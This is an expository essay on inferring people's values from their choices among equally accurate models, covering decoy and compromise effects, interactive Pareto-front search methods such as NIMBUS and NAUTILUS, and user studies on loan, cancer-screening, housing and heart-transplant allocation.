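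*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that people credit an option for its rank on each attribute they notice, not just for coming first. A regulator who gives 55% of her attention to wrong refusals and 45% to the approval gap favours B over C, because B is first on wrong refusals. When D joins the list, B falls from second to last on the gap, while C stays first. If first place earns two points, second earns one, and C and D share the point for second place on wrong refusals, C now beats B by 1.18 to 1.10. Her attention to the attributes hasn't changed, so any change in the weights the developer infers is an error.

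Researchers disagree about how common the attraction effect is outside the laboratory. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) cites studies by Yang and Lynn (2014), Frederick and colleagues (2014), and Trendl and colleagues (2021), none of which found the effect when people chose between realistic options described without numbers. Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that a decoy should work only if people can easily see that it is inferior and have no strong preference beforehand.

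A table of loan models meets both conditions for many people, because it consists of numbers, C is visibly better than D, and few people have firm views about approval gaps. But *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* also reports an experiment with gambles, again described in numbers, in which adding a decoy didn't make people more likely to choose the gamble that was better than it. Only about 1.5% of participants chose the decoy, so people apparently recognised that it was inferior. The decoy may instead have helped the rival gamble, which had a larger top prize than either of the others. The lender should therefore measure any bias towards C, but not assume it will be as large as in the pen experiment.

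Near-optimal sets contain many models like D, because a small change to a good model often produces a slightly worse one. Equally good copies cause a different problem. Suppose the regulator has no preference between B and C, and the developer adds an exact copy of B. The regulator might then choose C half the time and each version of B a quarter of the time. The Boltzmann formula would give C a higher value than B, although she doesn't prefer it. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) discusses both this similarity effect and the attraction effect.

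Developers can avoid both problems by removing duplicates and keeping only the models on the Pareto front, but the front depends on which attributes are listed. If D were a short decision tree and C a neural network, someone who values simple explanations might reasonably prefer D, and removing it would hide that option.

This would also remove model E from the earlier example, which has the same errors as C and a 10-point gap, and which helps to identify weights. E would act as a decoy if shown beside C, but the developer can still use it by showing it only with A.

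### Compromises

People are more likely to choose an option when the other options make it look like the middle choice. Itamar Simonson described this compromise effect in 1989, and it doesn't require an inferior option. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people two cameras, and half chose the cheaper one. When they added a third camera that was better and more expensive than both, 57% of people chose the middle camera and only 22% chose the cheapest.

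The original loan menu already contains a compromise, model A, which is between B and C on both kinds of error and on the approval gap. All three are on the Pareto front, so removing inferior models leaves the menu unchanged. A regulator who chooses A may dislike lopsided errors, as the regulator who squares them does, or she may just have taken the middle option.

Another menu can separate these explanations. Suppose the developer replaces B with model G, which makes 220 wrong refusals and 60 wrong approvals, with a gap of 1 point. This puts C in the middle. Someone who squares the two errors and ignores the gap will still choose A, while someone who prefers the middle will switch to C. All the models in both menus make 280 errors.

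*DeepHalo* (2026) sets out both effects by adding the influence of the other options to an option's own value. For option j on a menu S, the total is

u(j, S) = v(j) + Σ v(j; k) + Σ v(j; k, l) + …

where the first sum covers every other option k and the second covers every pair of other options. If k is a decoy for j, v(j; k) is positive. If k and l are extremes with j between them, v(j; k, l) is positive. In principle, a developer could estimate these terms and remove them. But with six models, each one has five terms of the first kind and ten of the second, for a total of 90. Nobody could estimate them all from the few choices that a busy regulator has time to make.

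### Visual tools and the builder's influence

People need more than a table to browse a near-optimal set with thousands of models. TimberTrek, the tool Wang and colleagues built for browsing decision trees, displays a set as concentric rings. The innermost ring shows the first question in each tree, such as whether a defendant has more than three prior offences, and each further ring shows the next question along a path. The 1,365 trees for the reoffending data contain 5,384 such paths.

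Each question's share of the ring depends on how many trees lie beyond it. TimberTrek puts questions about the same feature side by side, gives them similar colours, and orders the sections by number of trees. Clicking a section enlarges it. At the outer edge, users can open individual trees, compare them in separate windows, and save the ones they like with a comment explaining why.

This makes a large set manageable, but it gives the most space to the questions that appear in the most trees. A feature can appear often because the developer divided it into many yes-or-no questions, which gives the algorithm more ways to use it. The 33 trees that use neither age nor sex make up 2.4% of the set, so a user who browses by size will probably see many others first. The search panel filters by accuracy, height, the number of cases in the smallest leaf, and the features used. Wang and colleagues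 don't describe a filter for approval gaps, so a lender would have to add one.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the tool with two imaginary users. One, a data scientist named Mei, concludes from the size of the sections that prior offences matter most and sex matters least. She filters out age and sex, inspects the remaining trees and saves a favourite. The example shows what the tool makes possible, but not whether real users would notice the same things or choose the same tree if the sections were in a different order. Rudin and colleagues need such evidence for their claim that people can easily explore huge sets of well-organised models.

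Builders also influence the result when they remove models from the set before displaying it. To map one near-optimal set, Xin and colleagues kept only the best-scoring tree for each combination of features. This is reasonable for studying which features the trees use, but on a menu for stakeholders it could remove a tree with a much smaller approval gap because another tree with the same features made one fewer error.

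A lender who wants a particular result could make it more likely by choosing which models go on the menu, while reporting every figure accurately. Each of the models below makes 280 errors.

| Menu | Model the menu favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B, C and D | C | D is a worse copy of C |
| B, C and a copy of B with a 14-point gap | B | The copy is worse than B |
| A, B and C | A | A is in the middle |
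| A, C and G | C | C is in the middle |

An honest developer can create the same bias by accident. Stakeholders who see only the final menu can't detect it, so the lender should publish how the developer selected, grouped and ordered the models. The lender could also let a consumer group build a second menu from the same set of models. If people choose similar models from both menus, the lender has good evidence that it didn't steer them.

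### Testing whether a choice survives

A developer can measure these effects by randomly assigning half the participants to see B and C and the other half to see B, C and D, then comparing how often each group chooses C over B. An 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one in the pen example would require about 300 people in each group, which is feasible with a panel of applicants but not with one regulator.

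Random menus don't remove the bias on their own. If the set contains B, C and hundreds of worse copies of C, menus that add one random model to B and C will nearly always include a decoy for C. The developer should remove duplicates first and then vary which model is in the middle. He can also randomize the wording, describing the models' errors to some people and their correct decisions to others.

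With a single regulator, the developer has to ask the question more than once. The regulator could compare B and C with their results shown as errors, with their results shown as correct decisions, with D added to the menu, and with a worse copy of B added, answering other questions in between so that she doesn't just repeat her last answer. If she chooses C all four times, the framing and the added options probably didn't determine her choice. Someone choosing between B and C at random would also give the same answer all four times one time in eight, so a few more repetitions would be worthwhile if the decision is important.

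People can have good reasons to respond to what else is on the menu, so a changed choice isn't necessarily a mistake. The developer should show the regulator her conflicting answers and ask whether she learned something relevant from the added model. If she didn't, he can record that her preference between B and C depends on the display.

Reporting only the choices that stay the same across versions would create its own bias. Suppose 100 applicants answer all four versions, and 30 always choose C, 10 always choose B and 60 switch. The lender could truthfully announce that 75% of people with stable preferences want C. It should report all three figures, because the 60 people who switched are also applicants, and their answers give little support to either model.

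## Moving along a Pareto front

A menu of three or four models leaves out most of what a lender could build. Slightly different cut-offs or training settings give slightly different errors, so the lender may have thousands of models on the Pareto front, or even a continuous range. The regulator can then search step by step instead of choosing from a list. She looks at one model and says what she would like to change, the software finds a model to match, and she continues until she is satisfied. Researchers call this interactive multi-objective optimisation. A developer could try to infer her values from the model she stops at, or from the requests she made along the way.

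### Finding the next model

The simplest software asks for weights and returns the model with the lowest weighted sum. It can be hard to steer, because a large change in a weight may not change which model is returned. Suppose the regulator gives a wrong approval a weight of 1 and each point of approval gap a weight of 4. The software then returns C if her weight for a wrong refusal is below 1.45 and B if it is above.

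Andrzej Wierzbicki's reference point method asks her for the levels she would like instead. Miettinen and Ruiz (2016), in *NAUTILUS Framework*, give the formula that turns her wishes into a model, called an achievement function. With each attribute scaled by its range, it is

maxᵢ (fᵢ − qᵢ)/rᵢ + ρ × Σ (fᵢ − qᵢ)/rᵢ

where fᵢ is the model's level on attribute i, qᵢ is the level she asked for, rᵢ is the distance between the best and worst levels on the front, and ρ is a tiny number that mainly serves to break ties. The software returns the model with the lowest result, which is usually the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

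Suppose she asks for 130 wrong refusals, 130 wrong approvals and a gap of 9 points. None of the three loan models achieves this combination. The ranges are 80, 80 and 9, which gives the scaled shortfalls below. A negative figure means the model does better than she asked.

| Model | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Approval gap | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
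| B | −0.375 | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.625 | −0.375 | −0.67 | 0.625 |

The software returns A. If she looks at A and then asks for 170 wrong refusals, 120 wrong approvals and a gap of 5, the same calculation returns C.

In other methods, the user gives a direction of change. *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties* (Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024) tests three methods, including NIMBUS, in which the user sorts the attributes of the current model into five classes: improve, improve up to a stated level, keep the same, allow to worsen up to a stated limit, and allow to change freely. The user must ask for at least one attribute to improve and allow at least one to get worse. Starting from A, the regulator could ask for a smaller gap and fewer wrong approvals and allow up to 180 wrong refusals, which leads to C.

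Real-time navigation replaces these requests with sliders. The software computes a spread of points on the front in advance and interpolates between them, so when the user drags the slider for one attribute, the others move immediately. The lender could fill in the front between B and C by sending each applicant at random to one model or the other. If the regulator drags wrong refusals from B's 100 to 120, a quarter of applicants go to C, and the display changes to 160 wrong approvals and an average gap of 9.75 points.

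Someone with fixed linear weights would drag that slider all the way to one end, because each further step is worth as much to her as the last. If she stops in the middle, she may dislike lopsided errors, or she may show the compromise effect, a tendency to prefer middle options.

### Dents in the front

Weighted sums can also miss models altogether. On a graph with wrong refusals along the bottom and the approval gap up the side, B is at 100 refusals and 12 points, and C is at 180 refusals and 3 points. (Wrong approvals need no axis, because every model makes 280 errors in total.) The straight line between B and C passes through a gap of 7.5 points at 140 wrong refusals. A's gap at 140 is 10 points, so A lies on the worse side of the line, in a dent in the front.

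As in metric elicitation, the best model for a given set of weights is the last one that a sliding straight line touches. Whatever the line's slope, that model is B or C, never A. The reference point method reached A because it scores each model by its largest shortfall, and models with equal scores don't all lie on one straight line. Minimising one attribute while capping the others also finds A, which has the smallest gap among the models with at most 150 wrong refusals.

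A regulator who searches with reference points may therefore settle on a model that doesn't fit any set of linear weights. If she searches with weighted sums, she will never see that model. Every model she could choose will fit some set of weights, so the developer can't infer from a good fit whether she thinks in weighted sums.

The dent disappears if the lender can assign applicants to models at random. Sending half to B and half to C matches A's error rate and has a smaller average gap. But two people with identical records could then get different answers, and a regulator who finds that unacceptable still has a good reason to choose A.

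Dents occur in real cases as well as in invented tables. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of brachytherapy, a treatment that places a radiation source inside the body, in which the front between the dose to the tumour and the dose to the bladder was dented.

In *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, Steinle (2025) looked at how many models on a Pareto front could be anyone's favourite, using published scores for language models on traits such as fairness and privacy. Seven of the eight models in the DecodingTrust collection were on the Pareto front, as were 11 of the 21 in TrustLLM. Steinle drew up to 100 million sets of weights at random and noted which model had the highest weighted sum under each. Only four of the seven DecodingTrust models and five of the 11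 TrustLLM models ever came first.

He concludes that the others shouldn't count as trustworthy, since only an exceptionally narrow set of preferences would favour them. But some of these models may instead be in dents in the front, where a weighted sum can't find them. In that case the result reflects the scoring formula and is weak evidence of what people might want.

The DecodingTrust scores contain examples of both. RedPajama is the best of the eight models for someone who puts 90% of the weight on fairness, 10% on robustness to misleading demonstrations and nothing on the other six traits. Moving 0.2% of the weight from fairness to toxicity puts another model ahead. Very few people can have preferences that narrow, which fits Steinle's reading.

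Vicuna, by contrast, cannot win under any weights. The average of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's scores is higher than Vicuna's score on all eight traits, so at least one of those two models always beats it. Vicuna is therefore an exception to Steinle's expectation that every model on the front would eventually win with enough samples. Yet someone who required scores of at least 72 for privacy and 52 for resistance to adversarial inputs would have to choose Vicuna, because no other model in the collection meets both standards. Minimum standards like these are common in regulation, and a developer who removed every model that never won would remove the only one that meets these two.

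### Why people stay near the start

Every step along a Pareto front makes at least one objective worse, so loss aversion may lead people to refuse steps that would be improvements by their own standards.

Suppose the regulator gives each error of either kind a weight of 1 and each point of approval gap a weight of 4. By that measure, C is better than B by 36 units. But she starts her search at B and counts losses double. Moving to C would add 80 wrong refusals, which feels like a loss of 160, and bring gains worth 116, so she stays at B. If she had started at C, she would have stayed there too. Smaller steps between the two don't help, since each has the same proportions of gain and loss. A developer who saw her reject C and knew her other two weights would infer that she gives a wrong refusal a weight of at least 1.45, when her actual weight is 1.

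Anchoring can have a similar result. Miettinen and Ruiz use it to explain a 1997 study in which Buchanan and Corner observed that the starting point of an interactive method matters.

In the same year, Korhonen and Wallenius reviewed their practical experience and their experiments with human subjects. According to *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), they reported that people make mistakes, return to options they had discarded, and gradually learn preferences that were neither known nor fixed at the start. Searches often end after a few steps, perhaps because people are satisfied, tired or reluctant to accept losses. The final choice may depend on where the search began and which options came up along the way.

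Some of this dependence on the starting point may be harmless. A regulator who starts at the end of the front with the smallest gap learns early how many good borrowers an equal system would refuse, which could reasonably affect what she looks for next. But if only what she learns affects her choice, she should choose the same model from either starting point once she has seen both ends. A developer can check this by having her search again from the other end.

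### Starting from a poor point

Miettinen and Ruiz describe NAUTILUS, a family of methods meant to avoid the problem by starting away from the front. The search begins at a point where every attribute is at its worst level on the front. Each step improves every attribute, so the user never has to accept a loss relative to where she is, and only the last step reaches the front. Miettinen and Ruiz also cite experiments by Aloysius and colleagues (2006), in which people who had to make explicit trade-off judgements felt more conflicted about their decision.

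The user first says how many steps she wants to take and in what proportions she would like the attributes to improve. The software finds the point on the front in that direction, f, and moves part of the way towards it. With n steps left, the next point is

((n − 1)/n) × current point + (1/n) × f

Suppose the lender's Pareto front consists of all random mixes of B and C. The starting point has 180 wrong refusals, 180 wrong approvals and a gap of 12. The regulator asks for four steps and divides 100 points equally among the three improvements, which moves her toward an even mix of the two models.

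| Step | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Approval gap | Share of applicants sent to C, among mixes still in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 180 | 180 | 12 | 0% to 100% |
| 1 | 170 | 170 | 10.9 | 12.5% to 87.5% |
| 2 | 160 | 160 | 9.8 | 25% to 75% |
| 3 | 150 | 150 | 8.6 | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| 4 | 140 | 140 | 7.5 | 50% |

Every row is better than the one above it on all three attributes, but the last column shrinks because later steps can only improve on the current point. C makes 180 wrong refusals, so the first step, to 170, rules it out. The regulator has then given up the smallest gap available without being asked whether she minded.

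Miettinen and Ruiz recognise this drawback. Their software shows the range still reachable for each attribute and lets the user go back a step or change direction. This is sensible, but it partly restores the difficulty. A regulator who watches the ranges sees the best available gap getting worse as she moves, and has to decide whether the progress is worth it. If she doesn't watch them, her first choice of direction may settle the result.

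The starting point can also affect where she ends up. Suppose the lender adds model H, with 60 wrong refusals, 220 wrong approvals and a gap of 30 points. The regulator would never choose it, but it is on the front, so the search now starts from 180 wrong refusals, 220 wrong approvals and a gap of 30, and the ranges are wider. If she again divides her points equally, she ends at 120 wrong refusals, 160 wrong approvals and a gap of 9.75. The result changed only because the lender added a model she doesn't want.

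NAUTILUS therefore removes one cause of path dependence, the reluctance to accept a loss at each step, but adds others. Finding out whether this is an improvement overall would require people to search the same front from different starting points and in different directions.

### Three methods compared on students

Afsar and colleagues tested the NAUTILUS idea on 164 economics and business students at the University of Málaga, most of them about 19 years old. The students had to balance social, economic and environmental goals in a sustainability problem. Each used one method in a session of about 45 minutes. One group used E-NAUTILUS, in which the user picks from several possible next points at each step instead of naming a direction. A second group used NIMBUS, and a third used the reference point method. All the students answered questions during and after the search, mostly on scales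 from 1 to 7.

| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 64 | 44 | 56 |
| Average time | 16 minutes | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Satisfaction with own performance | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Went back to the beginning at least once | 9% | 43% | 18% |
| Stopped because they had found a satisfactory solution | 78% | 91% | 71% |
| Said the result was similar to what they had imagined | 41% | 39% | 13% |

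Students found E-NAUTILUS the least tiring and the easiest to learn, although they spent longest on it. Their frustration scores averaged 3.5 with E-NAUTILUS and 4.2 with NIMBUS. But NIMBUS users were significantly more confident in their final solution, and rated their method highest for responding to what they asked. The reference point method did not lead on any of the main measures. Some of its users wrote that they had wanted high values for goals that turned out to conflict.

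Afsar and colleagues suggest using a method like E-NAUTILUS to explore the front and one like NIMBUS to fine-tune the result. This would combine the strengths of both methods, but fine-tuning would start where exploration ended, so a bias from the first stage could carry over into the second.

Afsar and colleagues think unclear rules for classifying goals led so many NIMBUS users to start again. Restarting may also have helped by giving them a second route to compare with the first. We can't tell from the published results whether it did, because they cover the students' questionnaire answers and leave the solutions the students reached for later work. Two groups could report the same satisfaction after stopping at opposite ends of the front. The students also had little personal stake in the problem, and E-NAUTILUS set a number of steps in advance, which may have affected when people stopped.

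### Setting limits on treatment plans

Clinicians planning brachytherapy often think in targets and limits. They might want radiation to cover over 95% of the tumour and reject any plan that covers less than 90%, while keeping the bladder below a fixed dose. Chen and colleagues built a system called Active-MoSH that uses such targets and limits. The user sets a preferred level and an absolute limit for each attribute, looks at a few plans, and changes one level or limit at a time. The system also searches just outside the limits and shows the user a plan if relaxing one limit slightly could greatly improve another attribute.

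In the main trial, one expert replanned the treatment of three past patients, with 30 minutes per patient to balance six attributes. The aim was to match the plans that clinicians had approved at the time. Chen and colleagues scored each plan against the approved one, with 1 meaning equally good on average. Plans made with Active-MoSH averaged 1.11, while those made by choosing between pairs or by two forms of ranking averaged 0.80 to 0.82. For one patient, the expert found a plan that covered more of the tumour than the approved plan (96.0% instead of 95.6%) and gave the bladder a lower dose.

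This result is encouraging for treatment planning, though it comes from one expert and the score weights all six attributes equally. It provides little evidence about elicitation, because the approved plans supplied the goal. The same limitation applies to a second trial, in which 21 online workers chose magazine covers to match a balance of realism and vivid colour that the task specified. They rated Active-MoSH highest both for letting them express their preferences (4.25 out of 5) and for the effort it required (3.75).

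One result bears on path dependence. When Chen and colleagues removed the examples from outside the current limits, people kept searching for longer after a good image had appeared. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of lower confidence, though they note that tiredness or time pressure could affect the measure. Either way, showing people what lies beyond the part of the front they have explored is an easy precaution.

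The way Active-MoSH learns would be more of a concern if a developer used its records as evidence of values. When a user moves a limit, the system updates her weights as if she prefers the plans closest to the new limit. But a regulator might raise her limit on wrong refusals from 150 to 170 only to see how much the gap would shrink, and the system would still update her weights as if she preferred the plans closest to 170.

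### Asking in plain language

ParetoChat lets people make requests in ordinary sentences. A language model translates each request into weights, targets or priorities, and conventional optimisation software finds the solution. Ceyhan, who works for the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.com, tried it on records of how the company had assigned couriers to orders.

In one city, a user mapped out the main trade-off with four sentences. The user first asked for a balanced solution, which had a total delivery delay of 166 minutes and 340 minutes of travel to pick up the food. The user then asked for the lowest delivery delay (144 and 381 minutes), the shortest pickup travel (368 and 286), and something in between (177 and 329).

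In another city, the user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay. ParetoChat gave that goal 80% of the weight and found a solution with a delay of 288 minutes. The user asked again and got the same solution, then asked a third time and got 285 minutes with a weight of 90%. ParetoChat put delivery delay strictly first, as the user had wanted, only when the user named a technical method.

Ceyhan rightly concludes that users must be able to see and correct the translation. He also plans to infer people's preferences from the logs of such conversations. Those logs would need careful handling, because the language model guessed the 80% weight and the user never chose it. The company's software also accepts only weighted sums and strict priorities, so the logs would omit any solutions in a dent in the Pareto front.

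Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with NIMBUS and the reference point method by having another language model play the user. This simulated user looked at five to seven solutions on average with ParetoChat, compared with 9 to 25 for the other methods. ParetoChat's results were often competitive when the hidden preferences were linear, but it came last on every type of problem when the preferences were curved. Asking the simulated user to search for longer improved the results considerably. The tests can't show whether a person's preferences would change during the search, because a fixed formula determined what each solution was worth.

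### Fronts of language models

Developers can also produce a front of language models. They train one copy of a model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then average the two sets of parameters in any proportion. A new mix needs no further training, so in principle a user could move between the two values with a slider.

The copies often interfere with each other, because many training examples favour one value at the expense of the other. In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) deal with this by dropping the examples on which the values disagree most. They tested the method on Llama 2 and used reward models to score the answers.

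| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness only | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Trained for harmlessness only | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Merged without filtering | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Merged after filtering | 2.20 | 0.57 |

Even the unfiltered merge scores better on both helpfulness and harmlessness than the two specialised models do on average. Filtering improves both scores further.

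Filtering has a drawback for elicitation. Xu and colleagues found that stricter filtering moves the front outwards but also shortens it, which narrows the range of options. Someone who would accept much more risk for a more helpful model then has less opportunity to show it. The filter also removes the examples on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and a developer would need to ask about those cases to learn how people trade one for the other.

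The slider's position also doesn't measure how a user weighs helpfulness against harmlessness. A user who settles on 60% of the helpful copy has chosen a mixture, and may not know how much harmlessness she gave up for the last bit of helpfulness. To estimate her trade-off, the developer would need the front's slope at that point. The scores come from reward models, which sometimes disagreed with GPT-4, the second judge Xu and colleagues used. The experiments had no human participants, so nobody has yet reported what people would choose on this front.

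### Satisfaction and evidence of values

A person can be satisfied with many different models. If a regulator stops at B and says she is happy with it, the lender has good reason to think she finds B acceptable. But she might have been equally happy with C if the search had started there. Questionnaires about confidence, effort and satisfaction can't rule this out, even when people rate the method highly.

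A better test is to vary where searches start and compare where they end. The developer can randomly assign some participants to start at B and others at C, or give NAUTILUS users different first directions. If those who start at B stop on average at a mix that sends 30% of loan applicants to C, and those who start at C stop at 70%, the starting point explains much of the result. The developer should then report the range, from 124 to 156 wrong refusals, instead of an average of 140 that neither group chose.

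A single regulator who repeats the search may return to her first answer to be consistent, so the developer can change the front as well as the starting point. He could fit a rule to her first search, use it to predict where she will stop on a front built from another year's applicants, and hide the prediction until she finishes. Because the new models have different figures, she can't match the prediction simply by repeating her earlier answer.

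## Trials in which people compared models or policies

Few researchers have observed people choosing among equally accurate models to express their values. In the trials below, the options mostly also differed in accuracy or overall benefit, so each trial tests only part of the method. Some of the best-known work used simulated respondents, so it couldn't capture people misreading a table or changing their minds.

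### Ten people and a cancer test

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first user study of metric elicitation, which works out how someone weighs two kinds of error from her choices between pairs of models. The study was preliminary, with ten participants. They were 25 to 28 years old, all had degrees, and half knew nothing about machine learning. Hiranandani, a co-author, also calls the user study in the thesis preliminary.

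The participants imagined choosing a system to diagnose breast cancer. All the models used the same predicted probabilities, which came from the records of 699 patients, but each applied a different threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Each screen showed two models' confusion matrices side by side, as flow charts and bar charts, with figures per 100 patients.

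After some practice questions, participants compared pairs of models in five rounds of four comparisons while the algorithm searched for each participant's weights. They then compared 15 random pairs without knowing that the search had ended, and Ali and colleagues checked how many of these answers the weights predicted.

| Badness of a missed cancer, in false alarms | Participants | Answers predicted, out of 15 |
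|---|---|---|
| 31 | 2 | 13 and 15 |
| 7 | 3 | 13, 14 and 14 |
| 6.1 | 3 | 13, 15 and 15 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 11 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 13 |

The weights predicted 136 of the 150 answers, or 91%. Ali and colleagues point out that they had no baseline for this figure. Random pairs can be easy to predict, because anyone who thinks a missed cancer is several times worse than a false alarm will reject a model that misses many more cancers. A useful baseline would be to predict each person's answers from somebody else's weights. If those weights did almost as well, the search would have found little that was specific to that person.

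The largest ratios are also imprecise. The search stopped once it had narrowed the weight on healthy patients to a range about 0.03 wide. For the two participants with a ratio of 31, that range allows any ratio from about 20 to 63.

In interviews afterwards, all participants said a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They found it easier to compare models than to name a ratio, which Ali and colleagues count in favour of their method. But people who had no ratio in mind and formed one during the task would also have said that comparing models was easier.

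The interviews and recordings also revealed problems with the display. Participants struggled with some practice questions, perhaps because the flow charts ran in the opposite direction to the questions. After a few rounds they tended to ignore the bar charts. They wanted to see the share of cancers each model caught and a description of how each error would affect a patient. The lack of a description matters most for elicitation, because each participant had to guess what happens after a false alarm, and the ratios reflect those guesses as well as values.

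### Choosing from 25 policies

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) studied how to choose a policy for allocating housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. More than 66,000 people there were homeless on any given night, and fewer than 23,000 housing units had become available in the past year. The researchers used records of 22,165 adults to build 25 policies, each a short decision tree. Each tree used a person's survey answers to set their chances of getting permanent housing with support, short-term help with rent, or services only.

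The policies had 17 attributes. One was the expected number of people still housed after a year, two measured how simple the tree was, and the other 14 concerned fairness by race, age and gender. No one could compare all the policies on all these attributes, so an algorithm chose pairs of policies for people to compare. It kept every set of attribute weights that fitted the answers so far, with some allowance for mistakes, and looked for the question that would most improve its final recommendation in the worst case.

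When 50 simulated respondents made no mistakes, the algorithm always found each respondent's favourite policy within seven questions. When they made mistakes, it recommended a policy that ranked sixth or better. But each respondent was a random set of weights, and Vayanos and colleagues had designed each policy to be the best tree of its size for another random set of weights. The test therefore included no respondents who disliked lopsided results, for example, and no policies designed for them.

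Vayanos and colleagues planned to repeat the test with online workers and with officials from the Los Angeles housing authority. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with online workers, but on a different subject. Participants imagined working at a hospital in May 2020 and helping to decide which COVID-19 patients should get a critical-care bed.

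There were again 25 policies, each ranking patients by age and how long they had waited. Johnston and colleagues simulated the results using British data from April to July 2020. The screen showed two policies side by side, with the life-years saved and overall survival under each, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed for each of six age groups. The algorithm also used two measures of inequality between age groups, which the researchers did not show participants because they thought the measures would be hard to interpret.

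Each participant answered two sets of ten questions, one chosen by the algorithm and one chosen at random, with three unrelated puzzles between the sets. Some participants saw the algorithm's questions first, and others saw the random ones first. The researchers used each set of answers to recommend a policy. In the last question, participants chose between the two recommendations without knowing where they came from.

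Of the 193 people whose answers Johnston and colleagues kept, 38 had no preference on this last question. Among the other 155, about 61% preferred the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 39% preferred the one based on random questions, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). This is good evidence that well-chosen questions lead to better recommendations. The design is easy to copy, and a lender could use it to compare two ways of choosing menus.

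It is less clear whether the answers expressed considered values. Participants took 6.5 minutes on average to complete the whole questionnaire, which left less than 19 seconds per comparison between two policies with 14 figures each. Only 6% of participants were 50 or older, although the policies based patients' treatment on age.

Johnston and colleagues also argue that people's preferences varied widely, because 128 of the 193 participants (66%) gave a sequence of answers to the algorithm's ten questions that nobody else gave. But if everyone had answered by tossing a coin, about 83% of the sequences would have been unique. To separate real disagreement from careless answers, the researchers would need to ask some questions twice.

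### Making new policies between questions

A fixed list of policies limits what people can ask for. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues) describes PASTEL, a system that creates new policies as it learns what the user wants. It starts with a set of decision trees, asks the user to compare two from the Pareto front, and updates its estimate of the user's weights. It then changes and recombines trees to find ones that score better under that estimate, and asks the user about those.

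The tests used two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving around potholes. The attributes included how well a tree did the task, how deep it was and how many leaves it had. Milani and colleagues scored the final tree from 0 to 1, where 1 is roughly the best tree their search could find for the user's true weights.

After 20 questions on the balancing task, PASTEL scored 0.99, compared with 0.89 when it could recommend only trees from the starting set. In the driving task, asking all 40 questions before creating any new trees lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.72, apparently because the starting set contained few good trees to ask about. If a lender's first set of models is poor, the regulator could likewise run out of patience after comparing only models that nobody wants.

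Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on simulated users with 35 sets of fixed linear weights, partly because they didn't want to burden people with a study before the method was ready. Their results show that new options can help if preferences stay fixed. The simulation couldn't test whether a person's preferences would change as she saw new trees after every answer.

### Heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues used people's answers to develop a working policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States. Participants compared pairs of results on six outcomes, each shown as a rate and usually also as a yearly number, such as deaths or transplants. A third column gave the difference between the two options. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call", and could add a written reason.

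The researchers invited members of academic communities. Forty-eight people started and 26 finished, of whom 14 had doctorates. The other 22 quit after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. Those who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8.

"Too close to call" turned out to be a useful answer. If someone prefers C to A, the developer can rule out only the weights that clearly favour A, but if they say the two are too close to call, the developer can rule out weights that clearly favour either one. Zilberstein and colleagues' algorithm uses such answers this way.

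Participants then answered ten more questions about random pairs. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call", which the weights could match only by predicting an exact tie. The overall figure was 91.2% if cases where the weights favoured the rejected option by no more than 0.1 also counted as correct.

A tolerance of 0.1 is generous, since the policy that Zilberstein and colleagues eventually produced beats the existing one by only 0.133 under the participants' average weights. The exact match rate of 75.8% is harder to judge, because nobody knows how often participants would have repeated their own answers. If they would have repeated only 80% of them, 75.8% would be close to the best possible.

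Thirteen participants had written reasons for some of their choices, so the researchers tested whether language models could use those reasons to predict answers better than the learned weights did. The weights correctly predicted 82.3% of this group's answers. The best language model predicted 79.2%, and only when given the learned weights as a hint. This suggests that a weighted sum is a reasonable summary of the participants' choices, although the difference is about four answers out of 130.

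The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained a policy to score well under the averaged weights. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 to imitate the best allocations a planner could have made with hindsight. They then simulated April to December 2019 to compare the policy with the existing one and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most life-years.

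| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation | Existing policy | Most life-years | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplanted within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
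| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

With perfect hindsight, a planner could have reached 0.466. The new policy achieved 0.95 of that and the existing policy 0.66. These ratios depend on where each outcome's scale starts, which is partly arbitrary. By a more robust measure, the new policy closes 84% of the gap between the existing policy and the hindsight optimum.

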